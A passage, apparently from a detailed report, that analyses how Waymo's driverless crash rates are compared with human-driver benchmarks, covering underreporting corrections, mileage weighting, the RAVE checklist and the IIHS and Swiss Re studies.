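Raw counts can also distort comparisons between companies. Teoh and colleagues' sample has 488 Waymo crashes and 141 Cruise crashes, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Of these, 89 Waymo crashes and 50 Cruise crashes were or may have been worth reporting to the police, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Neither ratio accounts for miles driven, but the first is higher because it includes Waymo's many trivial contacts.

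Police-reportable crashes are therefore a better basis, though somebody has to judge which ones qualify. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers rated reportable and 16 percent of those they rated too minor. The ratings clearly reflect a real difference, but people don't always report the crashes they should.

Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes for its 271.3 million driverless miles. The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's own count.

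| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | 95% interval | Expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury to anyone involved | 183 | 157 to 212 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 63 to 100 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 58 |

Of these outcomes, airbag deployment depends least on anyone's judgement. "Any injury" has the most events, but it includes people who merely felt sore, and the human rate needs a large correction for injuries that were never reported to the police. Serious injuries matter most, but Waymo has only three such events, so its true rate could plausibly be nearly three times the observed one. Even then, it would be about 85 percent below the human benchmark.

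Serious injuries are also hard to compare between company and police reports. US police rate injuries on the KABCO scale: killed (K), suspected serious injury (A), suspected minor injury (B), possible injury (C) and no injury (O). Companies reporting under the federal order choose from "none", "minor", "moderate", "serious" and "fatal". The police scale has no equivalent of "moderate". The ratings also come from different sources, since a company reports what someone has alleged, while a police rating is an officer's assessment.

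Waymo deals with this by requesting the police report for every crash it has labelled serious or fatal and counting only those the police rated A or K. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. This check removes crashes that Waymo rated too high but misses those it rated too low, because nobody would request the report if Waymo called an injury "moderate" and an officer rated it A.

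The police check, or some other exclusion, has evidently lowered Waymo's count. Teoh and colleagues list two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024, based on the company's own labels, and two fatal crashes followed in 2025. Waymo counts only three crashes in the category, so at least one of these four is missing. There may be a good reason, such as a police officer rating an injury as less severe. Adding one crash back would change the reduction only from 95 to 93 percent, but the count still depends heavily on a few decisions about individual cases. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA add KABCO to its own form, which would remove most of the problem.

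### Why most comparisons leave out fault

Waymo says it doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes because fault is a legal determination. A practical reason not to is that the company would be judging its own crashes using recordings that outsiders can't see.

Crash counts that ignore fault don't show how seldom the self-driving car seems to be responsible. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 driverless Waymo crashes that were possibly police-reportable. They judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 and possibly in another 5, and that somebody or something else was mainly to blame in the other 54. They relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, so their judgement may be too generous to the company.

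But counting only at-fault crashes would miss crashes that a car helps cause without being at fault. In an invented example, human drivers hit the car in front once per million miles and are hit from behind once per million miles. A very cautious robotaxi never hits the car in front, but it brakes so often and so unexpectedly that other drivers hit it twice per million miles. The robotaxi has no at-fault crashes, but it is involved in two crashes per million miles, the same as the human drivers, so replacing one of them with it would prevent no crashes.

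Other drivers seem to hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, but they cause a larger share of the crashes Waymo still has. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. They would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo had 88. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of human drivers'. A careful driver can avoid most intersection collisions by watching for people who run the light, but can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

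The airbag figures fit the same pattern. When a human-driven car is in a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle, its own airbags fire about two times in three, compared with about one time in six for a Waymo. In a rear-end crash, the striking car's front airbags are the ones likely to fire, so we would expect this gap if the Waymo is usually the car in front. Differences between the vehicles' airbag systems could explain some of the gap.

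Insurance claims are an indirect measure of responsibility, because people mostly claim against a driver they blame. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. It found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. These reductions are larger than those in the crash data, as we would expect if other people cause most of Waymo's crashes. The two sources also differ in the outcomes and mileage they cover, so the gap is only a rough indication of who is responsible.

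### Harms that crash rates miss

Suppose a robotaxi stops abruptly in a traffic lane, and the two cars behind it swerve and hit each other without touching it. The federal order counts this as a crash involving the robotaxi if its braking contributed, or if someone says that it did. Police records don't list vehicles that weren't touched, so the human benchmark omits such crashes, and Waymo leaves them out of its published rates to match.

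Leaving contactless crashes out of both rates is reasonable, but the comparison is fair only if robotaxis and people provoke them equally often. If robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do, the resulting harm appears in neither rate. A count of the contactless crashes in the federal data would help settle this, but Waymo's summary figures don't give one. Since June 2025 the federal data have also left out the mildest cases, those with little damage and no serious outcome. NHTSA has declined to collect reports of near misses, saying they would add to the companies' reporting burden.

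Other harms involve no collision. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In some earlier incidents, responders had to move Waymo's cars themselves, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases". The agency gave companies until the end of July to propose solutions.

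If a self-driving car delays an ambulance by four minutes, any harm to the patient may appear in hospital records, but it will not appear in any crash database.

No one knows how much harm this interference causes. The published accounts of NHTSA's letter describe multiple incidents but give no rate, and human drivers block ambulances too. A fair comparison would need counts of how often self-driving cars and human drivers encounter emergency vehicles, and fire departments could supply some of those counts from their dispatch records.

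A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines, geofencing to keep the cars out of certain areas, and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA has asked for comments on its guidance, including how the cars should deal with emergency responders. For now, the closest thing to a systematic count is probably California's new monthly report of driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. It will record that a car blocked the road but may not identify who was trying to get past.

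## Building the human benchmark

A robotaxi company knows how far its cars have driven and which of them have crashed. Nobody has that information about human drivers. Police record some of their crashes, and highway agencies estimate how much they drive. Researchers have to combine the two into a crash rate that covers the same kinds of crashes, on the same kinds of streets, as the company's rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring the safety of AI systems in use, points out that a fleet's crash rate is of little use if this human benchmark is wrong.

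### From police records to a rate

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) provides the benchmarks from which Waymo's comparisons start. The researchers all work for Waymo, but they used only public data, so others can repeat the calculation.

Because crash rates differ greatly from place to place, the 2022 benchmark covers only the three counties where robotaxis were running: Maricopa (which contains Phoenix), San Francisco and Los Angeles. It combines crash data from state databases of police reports with mileage estimates from highway agencies. The agencies count traffic on a sample of roads and multiply the average daily count by the length of each road.

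The researchers then removed freeways, where robotaxis were not yet carrying passengers. The crash and mileage files describe roads differently, so the match is approximate. In Arizona, they kept a crash if the road's name ended in something like "Ave" or "Blvd", or if the speed limit was 45 mph or less. In California, they dropped every road under state highway jurisdiction, including some slow stretches that a robotaxi would use.

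They then kept only cars, vans and light trucks, and left out motorcycles, heavy trucks and parked vehicles. Where a police report didn't give the type of vehicle, they assumed the same mix as in the reports that did. They then divided the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. Each choice changes the resulting crash rate, as the figures for San Francisco in 2022 show.

| San Francisco, 2022 | Crashed vehicles | Miles (millions) | Per million miles |
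|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles on all roads | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles on all roads | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.39 |
| Passenger vehicles on surface streets | 5,049 | 862 | 5.86 |
| Of these, in crashes with a reported injury | 3,426 | 862 | 3.98 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5,015 | 862 | 5.82 |

Removing the freeways raises the rate by a third, because freeways carry more than half of the city's passenger-vehicle miles but account for only about 40 percent of its crashed vehicles. The choice of area has an even larger effect. The corrected injury rate for the whole country is 1.76, so a fleet that drove exactly like San Francisco's drivers would look more than three times as dangerous as the average American driver.

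The mileage estimates are less precise than these decimals suggest. Between 2021 and 2022, the estimate for all driving in San Francisco rose from 2,238 to 2,239 million miles, while the estimate for passenger vehicles on surface streets fell from 927 to 862 million. Drivers may have moved to the freeways, or the agencies may have divided the same traffic differently. A 7 percent change in mileage changes the human rate by about as much, and Waymo's published confidence intervals do not account for this kind of error.

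California's crash records are also incomplete, because police departments there must send injury crashes to the state database but not crashes that only damaged property, and some send few or none of the latter. Property-damage crashes make up 71 percent of police-reported crashes nationally, but 52 percent in the Los Angeles data and 33 percent in San Francisco's. The benchmark for all police-reported crashes in those two cities is therefore probably too low, which makes a fleet look worse than it is. Scanlon and colleagues prefer outcomes that are less affected by such gaps, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. They advise against using towed vehicles, because a robotaxi with a damaged sensor may need a tow after a minor collision that a person would drive away from.

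### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The calculation divides the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. Waymo explains why with the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. Counting both vehicles gives 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles, which matches each driver's record of one crash in 100 miles.

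Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet. The company's records show one crash in 100 miles, because they don't include the other car's miles. Compared with the figure of 0.5, the robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as the two human drivers, although it did exactly what they did.

In 2022 US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That comes to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would crash about a third more often than human drivers by the first rate and about a quarter less often by the second.

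Road safety agencies usually publish the number of crashes in their summaries, so the mistake is easy to make. Scanlon and colleagues found it, or the equivalent mistake with deaths, in six earlier studies, including Kalra and Paddock's. In 2021 the United States had 42,939 road deaths and 61,332 vehicles in fatal crashes, or 1.37 deaths and 1.96 vehicles per 100 million miles. Counting vehicles instead of deaths raises the rate by 43 percent, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the national death rate and the rate of 2.2 that Teoh and colleagues calculated.

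Waymo's employees had an interest in finding this error, since correcting it makes their cars look better, but the arithmetic is sound. But one reviewer of the earlier studies, Young (2021), called the vehicle rate improper. Crashes per mile is the right measure when the question is how many crashes a city's traffic produces as a whole, such as when a city compares its roads before and after robotaxis arrive.

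Counting injured people instead of vehicles creates the same mismatch. If the two human drivers' collision injures one person, their rate is one injury in 200 miles, while the robotaxi's rate for an identical collision is one injury in 100 miles. Outsiders also couldn't make this comparison for robotaxis, because the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash and not the number of people hurt.

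### Crashes that never reach the police

Many drivers settle a crash between themselves, so police records undercount human crashes. The usual correction comes from a study for NHTSA by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), who estimated that 31.9 percent of injury crashes and 59.7 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported. (One answer on Waymo's page gives the second figure as 69.7 percent, apparently by mistake.)

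If police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times the reported number. Multiplying by 1.32 would give too small a correction, because the missing 32 percent is a share of all injury crashes, not of reported ones. The researchers assume that police learn of every fatal crash, so they don't adjust that count.

The 32 percent is a fairly old estimate. Blincoe and colleagues combined a telephone survey published in 2015, insurance records, police data and other sources, so it is hard to put a confidence interval on the figure. It is also a national average, and there is evidence that reporting habits differ between places.

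Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark under a wide range of assumptions about unreported crashes. Its 82 percent reduction would be 74 percent with no correction for underreporting, 79 percent if people failed to report a fifth of injury crashes, and 87 percent if they failed to report half. For a fleet with a smaller advantage, the correction could determine whether its cars appear safer than human drivers. A company whose cars had 20 percent fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark would have about 17 percent more than the uncorrected one. Scanlon and colleagues suggest giving both results so that readers can see the range, but Waymo's headline figure uses only the corrected benchmark.

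For minor crashes, the correction for unreported crashes is too uncertain to be of much use. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) used recordings from volunteers' instrumented cars instead of a survey, and estimated that 84 percent of property-damage crashes went unreported. That means multiplying reported crashes by 6.25, while Blincoe and colleagues' estimate means multiplying by 2.48. The national rate for crashes with any damage or injury is 19.8 crashed vehicles per million miles using the first estimate and 8.9 using the second. Both benchmarks are respectable, so a company could choose whichever made its cars look safer.

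Serious injuries go unreported less often, though it's unclear how much less. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records miss 6 percent of seriously injured people. San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police reports, using its own definition of a severe injury, and found no police report for 39 percent of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33 percent of cyclists and 28 percent of pedestrians. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported serious injuries, which is reasonable because it counts its own crashes as serious only if the police rated them so. Police probably attend a larger share of serious crashes when a robotaxi is involved, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

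### Matching where the cars drive

A county rate treats all the streets in a county alike, but a taxi service goes where its customers are. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, another study by Waymo employees, adjust for this by dividing the map into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculating a human crash rate for each one. They then average the rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the fleet's mileage there:

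benchmark = (m₁ × λ₁ + m₂ × λ₂ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + …)

where m is the number of miles the fleet drove in a cell and λ is the human crash rate in that cell. The result is the rate that human drivers would have had if they had spread their driving across the map as the fleet did.

In the invented city from earlier, human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose they do half their driving in a crowded centre, where the rate is 8, and half in quiet suburbs, where it is 2. The self-driving fleet's rate is still 2, over 10 million miles.

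- If it drives 7 million miles in the centre and 3 million in the suburbs, the benchmark is (7 × 8 + 3 × 2) ÷ 10 = 6.2. The fleet has 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, rather than the 60 percent that the city-wide rate suggests.
- If it drives 2 million miles in the centre and 8 million in the suburbs, the benchmark is (2 × 8 + 8 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.2, and the reduction is only 38 percent.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 21.9 million driverless miles that Waymo had logged by June 2024. The table shows how much the adjustment multiplies each county's human rate.

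| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the multipliers are well above 1, so an unadjusted comparison would have understated Waymo's advantage. The multipliers for deaths are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Los Angeles was unusual in that the areas where Waymo drove had many more injury crashes per mile than the rest of the county, but their rate of serious-injury crashes was no higher, perhaps because collisions on crowded streets tend to happen at low speed. A multiplier for one severity therefore can't be used for another.

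The adjustment can also work against the company. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district with a relatively low crash rate, so the multiplier was below 1. It rose as the service spread to the busier north-east of the city. Early robotaxis in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, had a multiplier of 1.01 for police-reported crashes, compared with 1.14 for the later fleet that also served downtown. Comparing two periods of a fleet's record therefore requires a separate benchmark for each.

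Waymo raised its own benchmark by 38 percent, which invites suspicion, but outsiders can check the adjustment because the company publishes its mileage for each cell and the human data are public. The weak point is the quality of the human data. Road-by-road traffic estimates leave out many small local streets, and police reports can be vague about where a crash happened, so the cells have to be fairly large. Large cells combine dangerous avenues with the quiet streets behind them, which tends to pull the adjusted rate towards the county average.

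### Time of day and what else is missing

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove 40.5 percent of their miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers in 2016, the year for which Chen and colleagues had data. Human drivers had about 25 percent more police-reported crashes per mile in those hours than over the whole day. Adjusting for time alone raised the benchmark by 5 percent for injury crashes, 12 percent for serious injuries and 16 percent for airbag deployments.

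Multiplying these figures by the ones for location would count part of the extra risk twice, because busy districts and late hours overlap. A combined adjustment needs human mileage broken down by place and hour together, which the government's annual averages don't provide. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a new source of mileage data that distinguishes hours and days of the week.

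In July, Waymo (2026) published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, matched on place, day and hour. In 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 189 of the avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That is about 2.8 crashes avoided per million miles, compared with 3.1 on Waymo's main page, which matches only on place. The two figures cover different periods and mixes of cities, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how much matching on day and hour matters. But Waymo's cars still had a large advantage over people driving at the same hours.

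The human benchmark still isn't adjusted for weather. Waymo's cars stop in the heaviest fog, rain and blowing sand, and nobody has counted the miles people drive in those conditions. Chen and colleagues think such weather is too rare in these cities to matter much, but that would not hold in a place with hard winters.

The benchmarks also go out of date, because police databases appear months or years after the driving they describe. There is no complete human record yet to compare with Waymo's miles in 2026. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that the national death rate fell from 1.37 per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.20 in 2024. If injury crashes have fallen in the same way, a 2022 benchmark makes any fleet driving today look safer, relative to human drivers, than it is.

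Waymo's researchers have been filling some of the other gaps. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) extends the benchmarks to freeways. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covers fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas.

### Choosing the human driver

All these benchmarks describe everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo defends this choice as the standard way to judge a new safety technology. Researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking against the driving people actually do, because they wanted to know how the number of crashes would change. The data are also the best available, since police record crashes and highway agencies estimate traffic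 everywhere.

The objection is that most people don't think of a drunk driver as the standard to beat. Someone who always drives sober gains less from switching to a robotaxi than the average suggests. Waymo's researchers accept part of this objection in their paper on scientific consensus. They argue that automatic braking helps a driver who remains responsible for the car, while a Level 4 system does all the driving, so people expect it to behave as a responsible driver would and to avoid other people's mistakes as well as its own.

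Waymo tests whether its software avoids collisions as well as a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. It has not turned the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. For alcohol, the missing mileage may matter much less than drunk drivers' share of crashes. Suppose that drunk drivers account for 1 percent of miles and 10 percent of crashed vehicles. The rate for everyone else is then 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 91 percent of the average. If drunk drivers account for 3 percent of miles instead, it is 93 percent. If they account for 1 percent of miles but 20 percent of crashed vehicles, it falls to 81 percent. Distraction is harder to remove from the benchmark, because almost everyone is distracted some of the time, and records don't reliably show which miles and crashes involved it.

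Ride-hailing drivers look like the closest match to robotaxis, since both work in the same districts and stop often at the kerb to pick people up, and many passengers are choosing between the two, but data on these drivers are hard to find. Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2023) studied 5.6 million miles in San Francisco, driven mostly by ride-hailing drivers, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues estimated between 10.5 and 17.6 per million miles for crashes of any severity in the city. Ride-hailing drivers are unlikely to crash four to six times as often as everyone else. The Michigan team combined vehicle sensors with insurance claims and probably caught many light knocks that nobody reports, but it's unclear how hard a knock had to be to count.

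A hypothetical fleet with 15 crashes of any severity per million miles would crash 77 percent less often per mile than the ride-hailing drivers in that study. Its rate would be 15 percent lower than one of the other two figures and 43 percent higher than the other. Cruise published its own ride-hailing benchmark in September 2023. Anyone reading such a claim from a company needs to know what counted as a crash for its cars and for the human drivers.

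Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, instead used the crash reports that ride-hailing companies file with California's utilities regulator. They compared Uber's drivers in San Francisco with supervised automated cars and with the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. They counted crashes of any severity and warned that the human drivers' crashes were probably underreported relative to the automated cars'. Waymo says there is still no public source that gives both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

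The fourth candidate benchmark is the driver of a recent car. Robotaxis are fairly new vehicles, and new cars protect their occupants better and often brake automatically, so part of a fleet's advantage over older cars might come from the vehicle. The insurance study that Swiss Re led tested this by adding a benchmark for human drivers in latest-generation cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers, compared with 88 percent and 92 percent fewer than all drivers.

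Those percentages imply that drivers of the newest cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Some of that difference probably comes from who buys new cars rather than from the cars themselves. Either way, the difference explains very little of Waymo's result.

The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce its crashes, if they replace a representative mix of driving. If they mostly replace Uber trips, the ride-hailing driver is a better comparison. For someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive home sober, the right comparison is a sober, attentive driver. The choice matters less when the fleet's advantage is large. A fleet with 82 percent fewer crashes than the average driver still has about 78 percent fewer than a driver who is 20 percent safer than average.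 A fleet with 25 percent fewer crashes than average has only about 6 percent fewer than that safer driver, a difference that ordinary errors in the benchmark could easily erase.

### The RAVE checklist

Anyone building a benchmark makes a dozen or more choices like these, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether they were sensible. In January 2024, researchers met in Washington for two days to agree on good practice. The meeting led to the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. IIHS announced it in *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) as best practices for future evaluations.

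Seven of the 15 authors worked for developers of automated vehicles (four at Waymo, two at Cruise and one at Torc Robotics). Four worked for insurers or the insurer-funded IIHS, and four for universities and research institutes. The group is broad but includes no regulators or critics of the industry.

The checklist makes 15 recommendations on the quality, transparency and interpretation of a study, split into 43 items, of which 28 are required and the rest recommended. A study must use the same units for the fleet and the benchmark, address differences in how crashes are reported, name its data sources and their dates, and describe its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Where the best method is unclear, researchers should prefer the one that understates the safety of the automated cars. They should also not assume that a reduction in minor crashes carries over to serious ones.

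The RAVE checklist is surprisingly lenient about differences in exposure, such as location, road type and time of day. It recommends adjusting for them but doesn't require it. A study could compare a downtown fleet with a county-wide rate, list this as a limitation, and come close to meeting the required items. A strict reviewer could still object under another item, which requires methods that minimise bias, but that depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. There is also no independent body to decide whether a study complies. Waymo says its research follows RAVE and has published its own item-by-item assessment.

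The working group did not intend the checklist as a standard and expected standards bodies to take the work further. Waymo says they are now doing so. An ISO project on the same subject started on January 28, 2026, in the committee for traffic accident analysis, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page at DIN, the German standards institute. An entry with the same title at DPS, Albania's standards directorate, lists the project at the working-draft stage as of June 18, 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* describes recommended practices for assessing systems after deployment. The draft leaves out simulation and near misses, and it will become a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

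## Waymo's driverless record against human drivers

Waymo is the only company whose driverless record is long enough and public enough to compare with these benchmarks. Its own researchers have made this comparison several times, and IIHS and the insurer Swiss Re have made it using other methods. All found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall. The reduction ranges from 35 percent for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco to 95 percent for serious injuries in all cities combined. Much of that range comes from different estimates of how often people crash.

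### The company's own studies

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million driverless miles to the end of October 2023. Waymo's cars had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80 percent below the human benchmark of 2.80. They had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55 percent below the benchmark of 4.68. The injury result was based on about four crashes, where human drivers would have had 20, and it was not statistically significant in Phoenix alone. When the researchers counted crashes with any damage at all, three of six comparisons significantly favoured Waymo. They advised caution about that result because the human figures for minor crashes are so uncertain.

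By January 2025, the same team had data from 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), they could draw statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and serious injuries for the first time. They also compared eleven types of crash, and Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than human drivers' in any of them.

Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. Per million miles, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21.

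Waymo's injury rate has hardly changed since the first study. The human benchmark has risen by about a third, partly because the company now weights it towards the districts where its cars drive and has added cities. Today's rate is 82 percent below the current benchmark, but would be 76 percent below the old one of 2.80. The newer benchmark is probably fairer, but changes to the benchmark account for part of the year-to-year change in the headline percentage.

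### City by city

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

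Waymo's injury rate is 1.7 times as high in its worst city as in its best, compared with 3.4 times for human drivers. Waymo's reductions relative to human drivers therefore differ between cities mainly because the human benchmarks do, and they tend to be larger where people crash more. Los Angeles is a partial exception because it has both the smallest reduction in injury crashes and Waymo's highest injury rate.

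The airbag figures, which are not corrected for unreported crashes, vary less. The reduction in San Francisco is 84 percent, slightly below the figure for injuries.

Of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death, two were in the Bay Area and one was in Phoenix. Waymo had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, which is strong evidence that Waymo is safer there. It also had none in Austin or Atlanta, but that evidence is weaker. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no such crash about 3 percent of the time in Austin and 15 percent of the time in Atlanta.

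### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS also used Waymo's mileage and the federal crash reports, but they chose which crashes to count and built the human benchmark themselves. Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count. Teoh's team instead removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

The three authors reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and read the companies' accounts of each. They excluded 239 incidents because they happened off public roads (88), were not really crashes (76) or occurred while a person was driving (107). Some incidents were excluded for more than one reason. Two more accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes across all companies.

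For each crash, the three authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. They answered yes, maybe or no. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually answered no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They classified 80 crashes as yes, 79 as maybe and 577 as no, and counted the maybes as reportable to avoid making the cars look safer than they were.

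The human crash rate is based on police-reported crashes from California, Arizona and Texas, divided by federal estimates of mileage. It covers the built-up area around each city, excluding interstates and freeways. There were about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. That is 0.32 times the rate for human drivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Crashes known to have injured someone were 81 percent less frequent, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

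That 81 percent is very close to Waymo's own 82 percent, although the underlying rates are quite different. Waymo counts about 2.4 times as many injury crashes per mile for its cars as IIHS does, because it includes any crash in which someone alleged an injury. Its human benchmark is also about 2.5 times as high, so the two differences nearly cancel. Some of that is luck, since the studies also cover different years and mixes of cities, but it shows that a strict definition and a loose one can give nearly the same answer if researchers apply each one to both Waymo and human drivers.

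The study's weak point is its judgment of which crashes were reportable. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the final sample, the authors rated 25 as reportable, 39 as maybe and 308 as too minor. If only the 25 counted, Waymo's rate would be 88 percent below the human one. If all 372 counted, it would be 83 percent above. For Waymo's advantage to disappear, a reasonable person would have to consider 139 of the 308 rejected crashes worth reporting, which is hard to believe because most of them were light contacts.

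A smaller error is quite possible. The federal data show police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes rated "yes," 42 percent of those rated "maybe" and 16 percent of those rated "no." At those rates, the police would have been involved in about 180 of all 736 crashes, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted as reportable. They concluded that their method was conservative because the police had not been involved in every crash they rated reportable, but that reasoning leaves out police involvement in the crashes rated "no," by far the largest group. For Waymo's driverless crashes alone, the count would be about 83 instead of 64, and the reduction would be 59 percent.

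Jang found a likely reason in a similar exercise, in which a language model rated crashes for reportability from the companies' written accounts. Among crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model rated 46 percent as not reportable because the accounts never mentioned the police. Estimates based mainly on the accounts will therefore tend to miss some reportable crashes. But bystanders may be quicker to call the police to a car with nobody in it, and officers who turn up do not always file a report. A range of about 59 to 68 percent seems reasonable for crashes of this kind.

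The mileage data are a smaller problem. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal estimate fell by 18 percent for Phoenix and rose by 28 percent for the San Francisco area, and the authors suspect an error or a change in state reporting. These shifts roughly cancel in the total. Weighting each city and year by how much Waymo drove there gives an overall reduction of 69 percent, almost the same as the published figure.

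Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could easily be chance. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

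### Insurance claims

Swiss Re's studies used third-party liability claims, which can include collisions missing from police data, because drivers who don't call the police may still want their repairs paid for. Using claims also means no one has to judge whether a crash was reportable.

The earlier study, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over so short a distance, the absence of injury claims mostly reflects how rare they are. The later study covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

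Both studies weighted the human claims rate by the zip codes where Waymo drove. But human claims are assigned to the policyholder's zip code, so a suburban resident's crash downtown counts towards the suburb. Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier study also did not correct for road type. Including freeway driving normally lowers the human rate, and both the zip code method and the missing road correction probably made the comparison somewhat less favorable to Waymo.

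Swiss Re led this work, but Waymo employees did a good part of it. Three of the earlier study's six authors (Tilia Gode, Ruoshu Chen and Trent Victor) also signed Kusano and colleagues' paper with Waymo addresses. The later study also had six authors, including the same three and John Scanlon, also of Waymo. Insurers have their own reasons to get claims rates right, because they lose money if they underestimate them. Still, these are joint studies, and outsiders can't repeat them because the human claims data are private.

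### Intersections, rear-end crashes and crashes with no one else

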